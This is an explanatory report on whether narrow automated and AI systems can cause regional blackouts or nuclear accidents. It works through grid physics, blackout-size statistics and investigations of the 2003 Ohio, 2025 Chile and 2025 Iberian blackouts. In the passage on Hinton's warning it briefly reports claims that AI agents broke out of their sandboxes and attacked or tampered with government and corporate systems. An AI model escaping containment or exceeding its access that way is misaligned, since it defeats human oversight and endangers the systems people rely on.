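# Can narrow AI systems cause large-scale infrastructure failures? Power grids and nuclear plants

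## What is the claim, and what counts as a narrow AI system?

Power grids and power plants rely on automatic equipment. Devices along the network measure voltage and current many times a second, adjust the output of generators, and disconnect lines or customers faster than any person could. Most of these devices follow rules that engineers wrote, but grid companies have recently added software that learns from data, for example to predict the next day's electricity demand. Each of these systems can do only one job. The worry is that they could still fail badly enough to black out a region or wreck a power plant, perhaps even a nuclear one.

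Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on technology, predicted in a press release of 12 February 2026 that by 2028 misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" (Gartner, 2026). Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, said in the release that the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than a hacker or natural disaster. In the only scenario the release describes in any detail, a misconfigured predictive model misclassifies ordinary electricity demand as instability, causing needless load shedding (cutting off some customers on purpose to save the rest of the grid) across whole regions or countries.

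The release gives no probability or method. It also doesn't specify how long a shutdown must last, or how much of a country's infrastructure must stop, for the forecast to come true. Gartner's release for an earlier forecast about critical infrastructure (Gartner, 2021) at least described a survey of 401 people in industry. A similar survey would have given outsiders something to check in the 2026 forecast. Gartner refers its clients to a fuller report, so it may have a method that isn't public. It also sells advice to the security chiefs it addresses in the release, which is a reason for some caution.

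The forecast states no probability, but we can estimate the annual risk that would give it even odds of coming true. The G20 includes 19 countries, along with the European Union and the African Union. "By 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends, so the forecast covers between 36 and 55 country-years. If each country faces the same independent risk $r$ per year, the chance of at least one event in $N$ country-years is $1 - e^{-rN}$. For even odds, $r$ has to be about 1.3% to 1.9%, or one such shutdown per country every 50 to 80 years. Whether that rate is plausible depends mostly on what counts as AI.

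### Where the line around "AI" falls

Gartner's release doesn't define AI, but it does define the "cyber-physical systems" that the AI would be part of. These are engineered systems that combine sensing, computing and control to act on the physical world. Gartner's list of them includes industrial control systems, robots and drones, and would cover nearly everything that operates a grid.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for most of the continent's grid, offers a more useful starting point by defining narrow AI as AI that performs one kind of task, such as forecasting demand, and does not work outside it. This definition separates a demand forecaster from a chatbot well enough, but it is less helpful for older equipment. Many devices on the grid do only one task, and hardly anyone who installed them thought of them as AI.

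Conventional automation consists of relays, controllers and software that follow rules written by engineers and do not learn from data. A protection relay, for example, disconnects equipment automatically when measurements cross a set limit. An engineer chooses a maximum current for a power line and a time delay. If the current stays above the maximum for longer than the delay, the relay opens a circuit breaker, which cuts power to the line. Anyone who has the settings can predict what the relay will do for a given measurement.

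A learned system gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a person. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that operates most of the Texas grid, covers machine learning for forecasting and for "decision support", which is software that gives control-room staff live information and recommendations. A forecasting model can learn from past records how much power Texas needs on a hot August day. People can check its forecasts against actual demand more easily than they can work out how it produced them. In the roles ERCOT describes, a human operator still decides what to do with the output. A company could also connect a learned system directly to the equipment, so that its output changes a generator or a switch without a person approving each action. Engineers call this closed-loop control, and the risk looks very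 different depending on whether a learned system has it.

General-purpose AI agents are large language models with access to tools. They can take on many kinds of task, so they aren't narrow by anyone's definition. A utility might ask one to read a year of outage reports, work out better settings for a group of relays, and upload them. The agent's mistakes could then end up in ordinary equipment. A relay with a bad setting trips the same line whether an engineer or an agent entered the number, and an investigator who looked only at the relay would attribute the event to conventional automation.

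There is a decent case for counting a relay as narrow AI. Researchers in earlier decades used the term AI for programs made of hand-written rules. More importantly, some of the danger is the same, because the machine acts on a fixed and partial picture of the grid, too fast for anyone to intervene. The causes in Voster's list, the bad script and the misplaced decimal point, can lead to errors in any software that has settings.

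The case against counting relays as AI seems stronger. If every relay is AI, then "AI can cause a blackout" is a claim about automation in general, which power engineers have worried about for generations, and it adds nothing new about machine learning. The remedies also differ, because an engineer can inspect a relay's logic line by line and test it at its limits, and neither method works nearly as well on a neural network.

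Gartner uses both meanings. The causes Voster names could apply to a relay. But Voster is especially concerned because AI models are "black boxes" whose developers can't always predict the effect of a small configuration change, and that description fits only learned systems. Gartner also states that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. On most large grids, automatic generation control does this. Every few seconds, it uses the grid's frequency (the rate at which the alternating current cycles) and the power flowing to neighbouring grids to calculate the mismatch between supply and demand, then signals generators to raise or lower their output. The calculation is a formula that engineers have used in various versions for decades. Gartner's statement is true if that formula counts as AI, and mostly false if AI means learned systems.

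The same ambiguity affects arguments over whether AI played a part in particular outages of 2026. It is simplest to answer separately for conventional automation and for learned systems.

### Three claims that travel together

With that done, the original worry breaks up into three claims that people tend to assert in one breath:

1. Narrow automation, conventional or learned, can cause large-scale failures.
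2. Learned systems can cause them in the roles they have at present.
3. Either kind could cause a nuclear accident with a release of radiation.

These claims require very different evidence. A single well-documented blackout that began with a badly set relay would prove that narrow automation can cause a large-scale failure. It would prove almost nothing about learned systems, whose risk depends on what companies have connected them to. A demand forecaster may make large errors but control no equipment. Customers would lose power only if people acted on the bad forecast and the operators' standby generation then failed to cover the shortfall.

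A radiation release requires an even longer chain of failures. Reactors have a protection system, separate from the normal controls, that shuts them down when a measurement reaches a safety limit. A fault that shuts down a reactor unnecessarily costs money and may strain the grid, but it puts the reactor in the state its designers intended for when something goes wrong. Radioactive material escapes only if the fuel overheats and the barriers around it also fail. Evidence that software can shut down a nuclear plant is therefore not evidence that it can cause a nuclear accident, though news coverage often confuses the two.

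A reasonable threshold for a "large-scale" failure is either a loss of power to at least a major city or a whole state or province, or damage that keeps a whole power plant from running until it has major repairs. This excludes local outages. Generators trip and restart all the time, so a trip doesn't count unless it cuts power to a whole region. A brownout, in which voltage sags but customers stay connected, doesn't count either, although a deep and widespread one can lead to a more serious failure.

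"Cause" is also hard to define, because big failures nearly always have several causes. Suppose an automated demand forecast comes in too low, operators schedule too little generation, and then a storm takes out a transmission line. A workable test is whether the region would have kept its power if the automated system had worked properly and everything else had gone the same way. If so, the malfunction was a cause, though not necessarily the only one or the most blameworthy. A "yes" to any of the three claims is much weaker than Gartner's forecast, because a failure can be possible and still be unlikely to happen in any G20 country by 2028.

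### How a learned system goes wrong with nobody trying to break it

The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment of AI in energy infrastructure lists three ways an AI system can fail without anyone intending harm: bias, extrapolation and misalignment.

Bias is systematic error caused by unrepresentative training data. For example, a demand forecaster trained mainly on city customers may keep underestimating how much electricity rural homes with electric heating will use. Extrapolation is operation outside the range of the training data. In a cold spell more severe than any in its records, the same forecaster may produce a confident forecast with little data to support it. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goal a system optimises and its owners' goal. A battery controller rewarded for energy trading might sell all the battery's charge in the afternoon and leave nothing for an emergency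 at dusk.

Extrapolation is a particular concern on a grid because operators have the least slack in extreme weather, which is also the rarest weather in the historical record. A forecasting model can have a very low average error over the year and still be least accurate in the few hours when a mistake would do the most damage, since so few hours barely affect the average.

The misplaced decimal in Gartner's example is a configuration error. A misconfigured system might have good data, familiar conditions and the right goal, and still fail because a person entered a wrong value. The distinction matters for prevention because better training data won't stop typing errors. A second engineer who checks the settings file may catch such an error, but probably won't notice bias in the training data.

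### Malfunction, attack, and Hinton's "Chernobyl"

All of the failures above are malfunctions, in which the system does the wrong thing without anyone intending it. In an attack, someone or something is trying to do damage. The physical result may be identical, but evidence about one doesn't simply carry over to the other. Grid planners prepare for the sudden loss of any single major component, and an accidental fault will usually look like that. An attacker can choose several components and the hour when losing them does the most harm. A successful attack, real or simulated, therefore gives some idea of how much the grid can take, but very little idea of how often a faulty forecasting system or relay would cause the same combination of losses, unless many devices share one flaw and so fail together.

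Some failures are hard to classify as either attacks or malfunctions. An intruder who feeds false measurements to a learned system exploits its weakness at extrapolation, and the system's behaviour might look just like an accidental malfunction. A useful test is whether the failure would have happened without the intruder.

The most prominent recent warning about AI and electricity concerns attacks. In an interview that *The Guardian* published on 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's neural networks, said, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, Hinton stressed that he was referring to the scale of the 1986 reactor explosion at the Soviet plant and did not mean a nuclear accident. The article lists as possibilities an AI-enabled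 cyberattack on power infrastructure and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, likewise describes an AI-powered attack on an energy system that "causes a massive brownout". The AI systems could act alone or under human direction. Landymore connects the warning to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked or tampered with government and corporate systems. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* is vaguer. It describes AI triggering a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, and a reader who saw only this article could easily think the warning was about malfunction. Both articles quote Hinton as saying that the world could recover.

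The warning appeared again on 20 November in the headline of a Channel 4 News article, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). The article draws on a separate interview in which Hinton discusses superintelligent AI and systems that could build their own successors. These are very different from a demand forecaster. Hinton's prediction could come true even if every relay and forecaster on the grid worked as designed, so it is not a second expert opinion in favour of Gartner's.

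## How does a local fault become a blackout, and what usually stops it?

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use from moment to moment. When a large station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing as much power as before, and for the first few seconds the extra energy comes from the rotation of the generators still running. Conventional generators are heavy spinning masses, and all those on one grid turn in step, so they slow down together as they give up energy. Their speed sets the frequency, which therefore falls across the whole grid at once. When supply exceeds demand, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Engineers call this stored energy of rotation inertia, and Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, compare it to a bicycle coasting after the rider stops pedalling.

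Voltage depends on a different balance, that of reactive power. This is the energy that moves in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers as alternating current builds up and collapses those fields many times a second. It does no useful work, but a local shortage of it makes voltage sag and a local surplus makes voltage rise. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it, so high voltage tends to be a problem when the transmission network is carrying little power. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, so a grid can have a normal frequency everywhere and a dangerous voltage in one province.

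### How fast frequency falls

The time available to react to a loss depends on how fast frequency falls at the start:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0 \times \Delta P}{2 \times H \times S}$$

Here $df/dt$ is the initial rate at which frequency falls, in hertz per second, $f_0$ is the normal frequency, and $\Delta P$ is the lost power in gigawatts. $S$ is the combined rated capacity of the generators still spinning, also in gigawatts. $H$, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which those generators could supply their full rated output from their rotation alone. Typical power plants have values of 2 to 7 seconds, according to Denholm and colleagues. Multiplying $H$ by $S$ gives the stored energy. The 2 appears because energy grows with the square of speed, so losing 1% of its energy slows a generator by only about 0.5%.

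Suppose a 100 GW system with an $H$ of 4 seconds loses 2 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. At 60 Hz, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.15 Hz per second. If a 3 GW island system with the same $H$ loses 0.5 GW, a quarter as much, its frequency starts to fall about eight times as fast, at 60 × 0.5 / (2 × 4 × 3) = 1.25 Hz per second.

In most of the United States, the grid starts cutting off customers automatically when its frequency falls to 59.5 Hz. At these initial rates, the large system would reach that frequency in 3.3 seconds and the island in 0.4 seconds. The valves that feed more steam or water to a turbine take seconds to have much effect, so on the island some customers would probably lose power before the generators could help.

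In practice, frequency falls a little more slowly, because many motors draw less power as they slow down. In an example from Denholm and colleagues, a 30 GW grid loses a 1 GW plant, and frequency takes 2.2 seconds to fall to 59.5 Hz, compared with 1.8 seconds without this effect. Doubling the loss cuts the time to about 1 second.

The harm a malfunctioning automated system can do therefore depends as much on the size of the grid as on the size of the error. A fault would have to remove almost 17 GW at once to make the 100 GW system's frequency fall as fast as the island's. Small grids can compensate, for example with batteries that respond much faster than a steam valve, but they can tolerate only smaller errors.

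### What acts, and in what order

Inertia immediately slows the fall in frequency but doesn't stop it. The effect lasts a few seconds, which gives the generators' automatic response time to begin. A device called a governor tracks a generator's speed and, when the speed drops, opens a valve to send more steam or water to the turbine. This works only if the generator is running below full output. If enough generators respond, the frequency usually stops falling within about ten seconds and settles somewhat below normal.

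Over the following seconds and minutes, automatic generation control restores the frequency by drawing on reserve capacity at other plants, which also frees the governors to respond to the next loss. The N-1 rule requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, so operators hold at least enough reserve to replace the largest single source of power and leave spare capacity on the lines. If three identical lines can each carry 100 MW, the rule allows 200 MW across all three, because any two must be able to carry the whole flow if the third fails.

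Protection relays act faster than most of the grid's other safeguards. When a tree causes a short circuit on a line, a relay typically disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second, which removes the short circuit from the grid. The great majority of faults end there, and customers notice a flicker at most.

If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically start shedding load. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires grid companies to call on generators and storage before they shed any load, but only "where the rate of change of frequency allows it". On the 3 GW island, the frequency might fall too fast for that.

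The regulation's thresholds indicate how much load operators are prepared to lose. In Continental Europe, which runs at 50 Hz, the European Commission requires shedding to start at 49 Hz with 5% of a country's load. By 48 Hz the total must reach 45%, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. On Ireland's much smaller grid, shedding has to increase faster, starting at 48.85 Hz and reaching 60% by 48.5 Hz. In North America, an earlier version of the load-shedding rule, NERC's *Standard PRC-006-2*, required designs that could cope with a shortfall of up to 25% of the load in an isolated area.

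Load shedding cuts off some customers, but it often means the grid has survived. Britain had such an event in August 2019, when over 1 million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). That is close to or over the threshold set earlier for a large-scale failure, even though the defences worked as designed.

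Relays can also split the grid by opening the lines between regions that have fallen out of step. A region with enough of its own generation may then keep its power while its neighbour has a blackout. All of this can happen within seconds, before control room operators understand what is happening. Operators matter more in slower emergencies, where they have minutes to reroute power, start plants or disconnect customers by hand.

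The last resort is a black start, which means restarting the grid after it has lost power. A few plants that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, energise nearby lines, and operators then add generators and customers piece by piece. This takes hours, and UKERC reports that the last customers waited about 17 hours for power after the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

### How the same defences spread a failure

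Several of these defences work by disconnecting something, and every disconnection is a new disturbance. Suppose the three lines above are carrying 80 MW each, for a total of 240 MW, in breach of the N-1 rule. A relay correctly opens one of them. The other two now carry 120 MW each, 20% over their limit. They heat up and sag, and if nobody reduces the flow in time, they too will fault or their relays will open them. All three lines are then out of service without any relay having malfunctioned, and the 240 MW moves to whatever routes remain.

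*Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (Zhou, Li and Lu, 2026) describes a simple loop that researchers use to simulate this kind of cascade. The program removes the failed line, recalculates the flow on every other line, removes any line that now exceeds its capacity, and repeats until nothing changes. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, in one model, a line's chance of failing next is statistically independent of its distance through the network from the last failure. Power redistributes over all the available paths at once, so the next overload can appear far away, perhaps on equipment that another company runs.

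Generators also disconnect to avoid damage. Running well below normal speed can damage a steam turbine's blades, and excessive voltage can damage insulation, so owners install relays that disconnect the generator before this happens. In a shortage, each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse for the rest. To prevent this, grid codes require generators to stay connected through certain disturbances, but the requirements only help if the settings inside each plant match them. Load shedding can also remove supply by mistake. If a relay disconnects a neighbourhood full of solar panels at noon, the grid may lose nearly as much generation as demand.

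Voltage failures are harder to stop because most of the defences above respond to frequency. *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), an investigation under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces one such failure to low overnight demand. Lightly loaded lines pushed the voltage on the 400 kV network above its normal limit of 420 kV. At 02:26, relays began disconnecting the transformers that link this network to the 110 kV network, which supplies the country's customers. Staff reconnected two transformers, but they tripped again. At 04:59 the two networks separated completely, cutting off about 485 MW of demand.

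The 400 kV network stayed live throughout, and the investigators found no frequency deviation affecting Continental Europe, so governors and frequency relays had nothing to correct. The advance security analysis had classed the grid as N-1 secure for power flows, but it also predicted that every 400 kV node in the country would exceed its voltage limits. The N-1 check seems to have been sound for line overloads, but it did not cover the voltage problem.

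Load shedding can make high voltage worse, because transmission lines produce more reactive power when they carry less load. This happened in the Iberian blackout, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

### What the records of past blackouts show

Cascades that become large blackouts are rare, but less rare than the pattern of small outages might suggest. In the best-known work on this, Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and colleagues found that blackout sizes in North American records from 1984 to 1998 roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a blackout falls slowly as its size grows. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) gives exponents of 1.3 to 2.0 for that dataset, with size measured by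 the energy not delivered to customers, and lists similar results from New Zealand, China and Norway.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, used newer US government records, covering 1,341 events between 2002 and 2018. They counted affected customers and fitted the 448 largest events, those above about 140,000 customers, to

$$P(\text{size} > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha}$$

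where $C$ is a constant. They estimated $\alpha$ at 1.31, give or take 0.08. A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a blackout about 20 times less likely ($10^{1.31} \approx 20$). If blackout sizes followed a bell curve instead, a blackout ten times the typical size would be so unlikely that planners could ignore it.

The exponent also determines which blackouts do the most harm in total. With $\alpha$ at 1.31, each tenfold step up in size adds about half as many lost customers as the step below it, so the rare giants matter a lot without dominating. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the giants dominate. Some models treat a cascade as a branching process, in which each failure sets off a random number of others, and these imply an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Nesti and colleagues object that such models leave out the physics of power flow. They add that fitting a single curve to all the data, small events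 included, would also give a value below 1, while methods focused on the tail give one above it. (Published exponents can be hard to compare, because some authors quote the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one than the $\alpha$ used here.)

Not everyone accepts the power law. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) tested it on European outage data and found that it could not be assumed for the whole dataset, and that the record was too short to support any claim about a critical point. Giant blackouts are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the fit. Still, heavy tails keep appearing in outage data. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) finds one in a local distribution network and reasonably argues that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet, though it notes that extrapolating beyond the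 observed data is uncertain.

Researchers disagree more about why the tail is heavy. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues suggested self-organized criticality, which is usually illustrated with a sandpile. The pile grows one grain at a time until it is always close to sliding, and a single grain can then start an avalanche of any size. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) applies this picture to grids. Growing demand pushes a grid closer to its limits, and the upgrades that follow a blackout move it away from them for a while.

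Nesti and colleagues explain the wide range of blackout sizes much more simply, by the wide range of city sizes. When line failures leave part of a grid short of power, the size of the shortage depends mostly on the largest city in that part. The populations of US cities have a tail exponent of 1.37, close to the 1.31 for blackouts. The team also simulated the German grid by removing one random line at a time. Nearly 98% of the resulting blackouts split the network only once at moderate loading, and 90% did at high loading, which doesn't look much like a long avalanche. But their German model, with fewer than 600 nodes, was too small to reproduce the power law, and the similar exponents could be a coincidence.

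In other simulations, almost all blackouts are either tiny or take down a large share of the grid. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, reconcile this result with the power law by varying the model's assumptions, including how much overload a line can tolerate and how overloaded lines fail.

The dispute over causes has limited bearing on automation, because in both models a small trigger can precede a huge blackout. The trigger is one grain in the sandpile model and one line in the city-size model. The same trigger produces far more small outcomes than large ones, and the size of the outcome depends mainly on the state of the grid and where the fault occurs. The heavy tail is therefore good evidence that a minor software error could be the first step in a major blackout, but it is no evidence that any particular error is likely to be.

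Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that the world has one or two major power outages a year, each with many interacting causes. For Gartner's forecast to have even odds of coming true, misconfigured AI would have to shut down infrastructure in some G20 country about once every three or four years. If those shutdowns were all power failures, they would equal roughly an eighth to a third of the world's current total of major outages.

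### When a local error becomes a regional failure

Given these defences, a local error should stay local unless it meets one of four conditions. Meeting one doesn't guarantee a blackout, and the worst cases usually meet several.

- The error is large. It removes more supply or demand than the reserves and governors can make up for, which takes far less on an island than on a continental grid.
- It strikes in many places at once. The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but a shared setting or software version can disconnect dozens of components that planners had treated as independent.
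- Operators can't see it. They may have several minutes to relieve an overloaded line, but only if they know about it, and in the North American blackout of August 2003 a failed alarm system left them unaware of the trouble.
- It arrives when the grid is already weak, with lines near their limits, reserves committed elsewhere or voltage drifting out of range, so that an error the grid would absorb on most days is enough to start a cascade.

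## Have ordinary automated systems caused blackouts before?

Yes, and official investigators have reconstructed some cases almost second by second. In Ohio in 2003, a software fault hid a growing emergency from the control room. In Chile in February 2025, a protection system disconnected a major line that it should have left in service. In Spain two months later, power plants followed a fixed rule that made a voltage problem worse, and some then disconnected earlier than they should have.

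### North America, 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout hit an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, across eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission grid. Its operators relied on software that collected measurements from across the network and raised an alarm whenever a line disconnected or a reading crossed a limit. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so the operators assumed the grid was fine when there were no alarms. MISO, a regional coordinator, provided a second check. It ran a state estimator, a program that calculates the grid's voltages and flows by fitting incomplete measurements to a mathematical model. MISO then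 used another program to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or generator.

MISO's check failed first. At about 12:15, the state estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic five-minute runs and corrected the model, but forgot to switch the runs back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then a second line had hit a tree and disconnected. The model didn't receive that line's status automatically either, so the estimator failed again. Until 15:41, MISO had no working check of whether the grid could withstand the next loss.

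FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the system went on collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies, but the operators received no more alarms. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the software moved automatically to a backup server. This would normally have solved the problem, but the program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that every process was running. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

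Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345 kV lines in the Cleveland area within 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that had grown too close to the wires. The first line failed at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated limit. The second failed at 15:32 at 88%, and the third at 15:41 at 93% of its emergency limit.

American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had briefly opened, and staff at a nuclear plant called about voltage spikes. The operators there had received no alarms matching these reports, so they discounted them. One suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem". No operator told the IT staff until 15:42 that the screens had stopped updating.

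By then power had shifted onto the smaller 138 kV lines, which were sagging and failing in turn. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, the last 345 kV route into northern Ohio from the southeast, opened as well. It had not touched a tree, and there was no short circuit. Its relay was of a common type that divides the line's voltage by its current to get the apparent impedance:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so a low impedance $Z$ (voltage divided by current) usually indicates a fault. The relay's "zone 3" setting covers faults well beyond the end of the line, as a backup for other relays. According to the task force's modelling, the Sammis-Star line was carrying 120% of its rated current at about 91% of normal voltage. Its impedance was therefore about 0.91 / 1.2, or 76% of the value at full rated current and normal voltage. The relay could not distinguish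 this from a distant short circuit, so it opened the line, as its designers intended.

Zone 3 relays on other overloaded lines did the same across Ohio and Michigan. The task force concluded that these relays spread the cascade further and faster, which left operators less time to react. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star opened, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

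### How much of the 2003 blackout was the software's fault?

FirstEnergy's own analysis found that the alarm process stalled while handling one alarm and never finished. According to press reports in 2004, engineers at GE, which supplied the software, found that the underlying bug was a race condition. In a race condition, two processes use the same data at the same moment, and the result depends on which gets there first. For example, one process may read an entry while the other is still changing it, and get a mix of old and new data. Usually the two don't overlap and nothing goes wrong. In the alarm software, such a clash reportedly corrupted the shared data and left the process stuck in a loop.

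Testers can easily miss such a bug because the same inputs work on almost every run. FirstEnergy told the investigators that its alarms had failed before, but never in this way. The company also had no separate alarm to warn operators that the main one had stopped.

If the alarms had worked and everything else had gone the same way, operators would have had time to keep the region's power on. They would have known about the first lost line at 15:05, an hour before Sammis-Star opened, and they had 30 minutes under the reliability rules to make the grid secure again. The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off 500 to 1,000 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. By 16:05, operators would have needed to cut off 1,500 MW, only about 2.4% of the demand that the blackout eventually cut off.

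It is less clear that the operators would have used the time. They had no simulator training for emergencies. FirstEnergy had a tool for testing whether the grid could withstand the next equipment loss, and it was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. Even after the operators began to understand the situation at around 15:45, they didn't cut off any customers. The alarm failure was probably a cause of the blackout, but the blackout might have happened even with working alarms.

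The evidence for trees as a cause is stronger. A line loaded to 44% of its limit should not fail unless something touches it. FirstEnergy cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, and the task force blamed the industry's standards as well as the company. It said the most important causes were the loss of lines to trees and the computer failures that left operators unaware of their situation. The computer failures took away the operators' best chance of stopping a blackout that had started for other reasons.

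### Chile, 25 February 2025

In Chile, the automatic equipment itself triggered the blackout. The official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), records that both circuits of a 500 kV line between the Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar substations disconnected at 15:16. The national grid then lost 11,066 MW, all of its demand.

The line's owner, Interchile, told the national grid coordinator that the blackout began with an "unwanted operation" of the line's protection systems, according to Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile*. This means the systems disconnected the line when there was no need to. Juan Carlos Olmedo, who chaired the coordinator's board, gave the same explanation, the newspaper Hoy Día reported, though he mentioned the line's control systems as well as its protection. The two organisations had reason to blame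 each other, so their agreement makes this explanation more credible.

The line was carrying about 1,800 MW, or 16% of national demand. Losing it split Chile's long, narrow grid in two. The northern part had more generation than it could use, so its frequency rose, while the part around Santiago had too little. The line's second circuit didn't serve as a backup because the protection opened both circuits, and the N-1 rule covers the loss of only one.

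Load shedding can handle a shortfall of this size, so the loss did not have to black out the country. In 2020, Chile's engineers had designed an automatic defence plan for extreme losses, but it was still not in service, and a study commissioned by the coordinator called the delay unjustifiable. The electricity regulator later brought charges against the coordinator and eight companies, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*.

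La Tercera also describes an audit of Transelec, a transmission company, by the US consultancy Quanta Technology. The auditors concluded that Transelec had not carried out required tests that would have revealed possible weaknesses in the power supply to its control building. Such faults matter most after a blackout, when operators need their screens and remote switches to restore the grid.

About 95% of Chile's 20 million people lost power, the news site La Página reported, and the government imposed a night-time curfew. By midnight, almost nine hours after the line opened, the coordinator had restored 90% of household consumption.

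The protection's role is easier to judge here than the alarm software's role in Ohio. If the protection had not disconnected the line, the grid would not have lost 1,800 MW that afternoon. The missing defence plan helps explain why the blackout covered the whole country, but the protection was still a cause.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout had no comparable single trigger. A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators investigated it for almost a year. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing that accompanied the panel's report, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind to involve excessive voltage. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report. The trade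 publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

The first signs of trouble were two periods between 12:03 and 12:22 when power swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still within its normal range. It then began to rise at many points at once, just as large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW.

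A fixed rule in those plants' controls added to the rise. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the useful power they produced:

$$Q = P \times \tan\varphi$$

Here $P$ is useful power, $Q$ is reactive power, and $\cos\varphi$ is the power factor. With a power factor of 0.98, $Q$ is about 20% of $P$. Plants that cut their output by 500 MW would also absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, leaving a surplus that pushes voltage up. The formula doesn't include voltage, so the controls couldn't correct for it. A plant in voltage-control mode absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. According to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, Spanish rules had required plants to have this capability for many years, but nobody used it. The grid operator planned to start using it in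 late 2025.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more followed across several provinces within about two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. They lost their last connection to France five seconds later.

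Some of the plants should have stayed connected for longer. The panel found that some overvoltage relays had thresholds below the legal requirement, and others acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to Digital Substation. But even compliant relays had little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some of the same plants might have disconnected a moment later even with correct settings. The panel also couldn't establish why some generators disconnected, because data was missing, according to pv magazine.

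A lack of automation contributed too. Spain's operators connected shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the total reactor capacity was in use. They had no time to connect the rest. Several conventional power plants also absorbed less reactive power than the operator had instructed. Automatic load shedding, which responds to frequency, worked as designed but couldn't stop a voltage cascade.

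Power Magazine reports that no single factor would have caused the collapse alone, but fixing one of them might still have prevented it. The panel's simulations show that a larger margin of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. The fixed power factor is therefore a more convincing cause than the early disconnections, although it was not a malfunction in the usual sense, because the controls did what the rules allowed. Those rules were badly suited to a grid with so much solar power.

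### Was AI to blame for the Iberian blackout?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) presents the blackout as a lesson about AI. Xiao, Wu and colleagues write that the grid had "extensive AI integration", and that its AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when operators most needed them. They attribute these failures to incomplete data about fast disturbances and to objectives that gave too little weight to stability.

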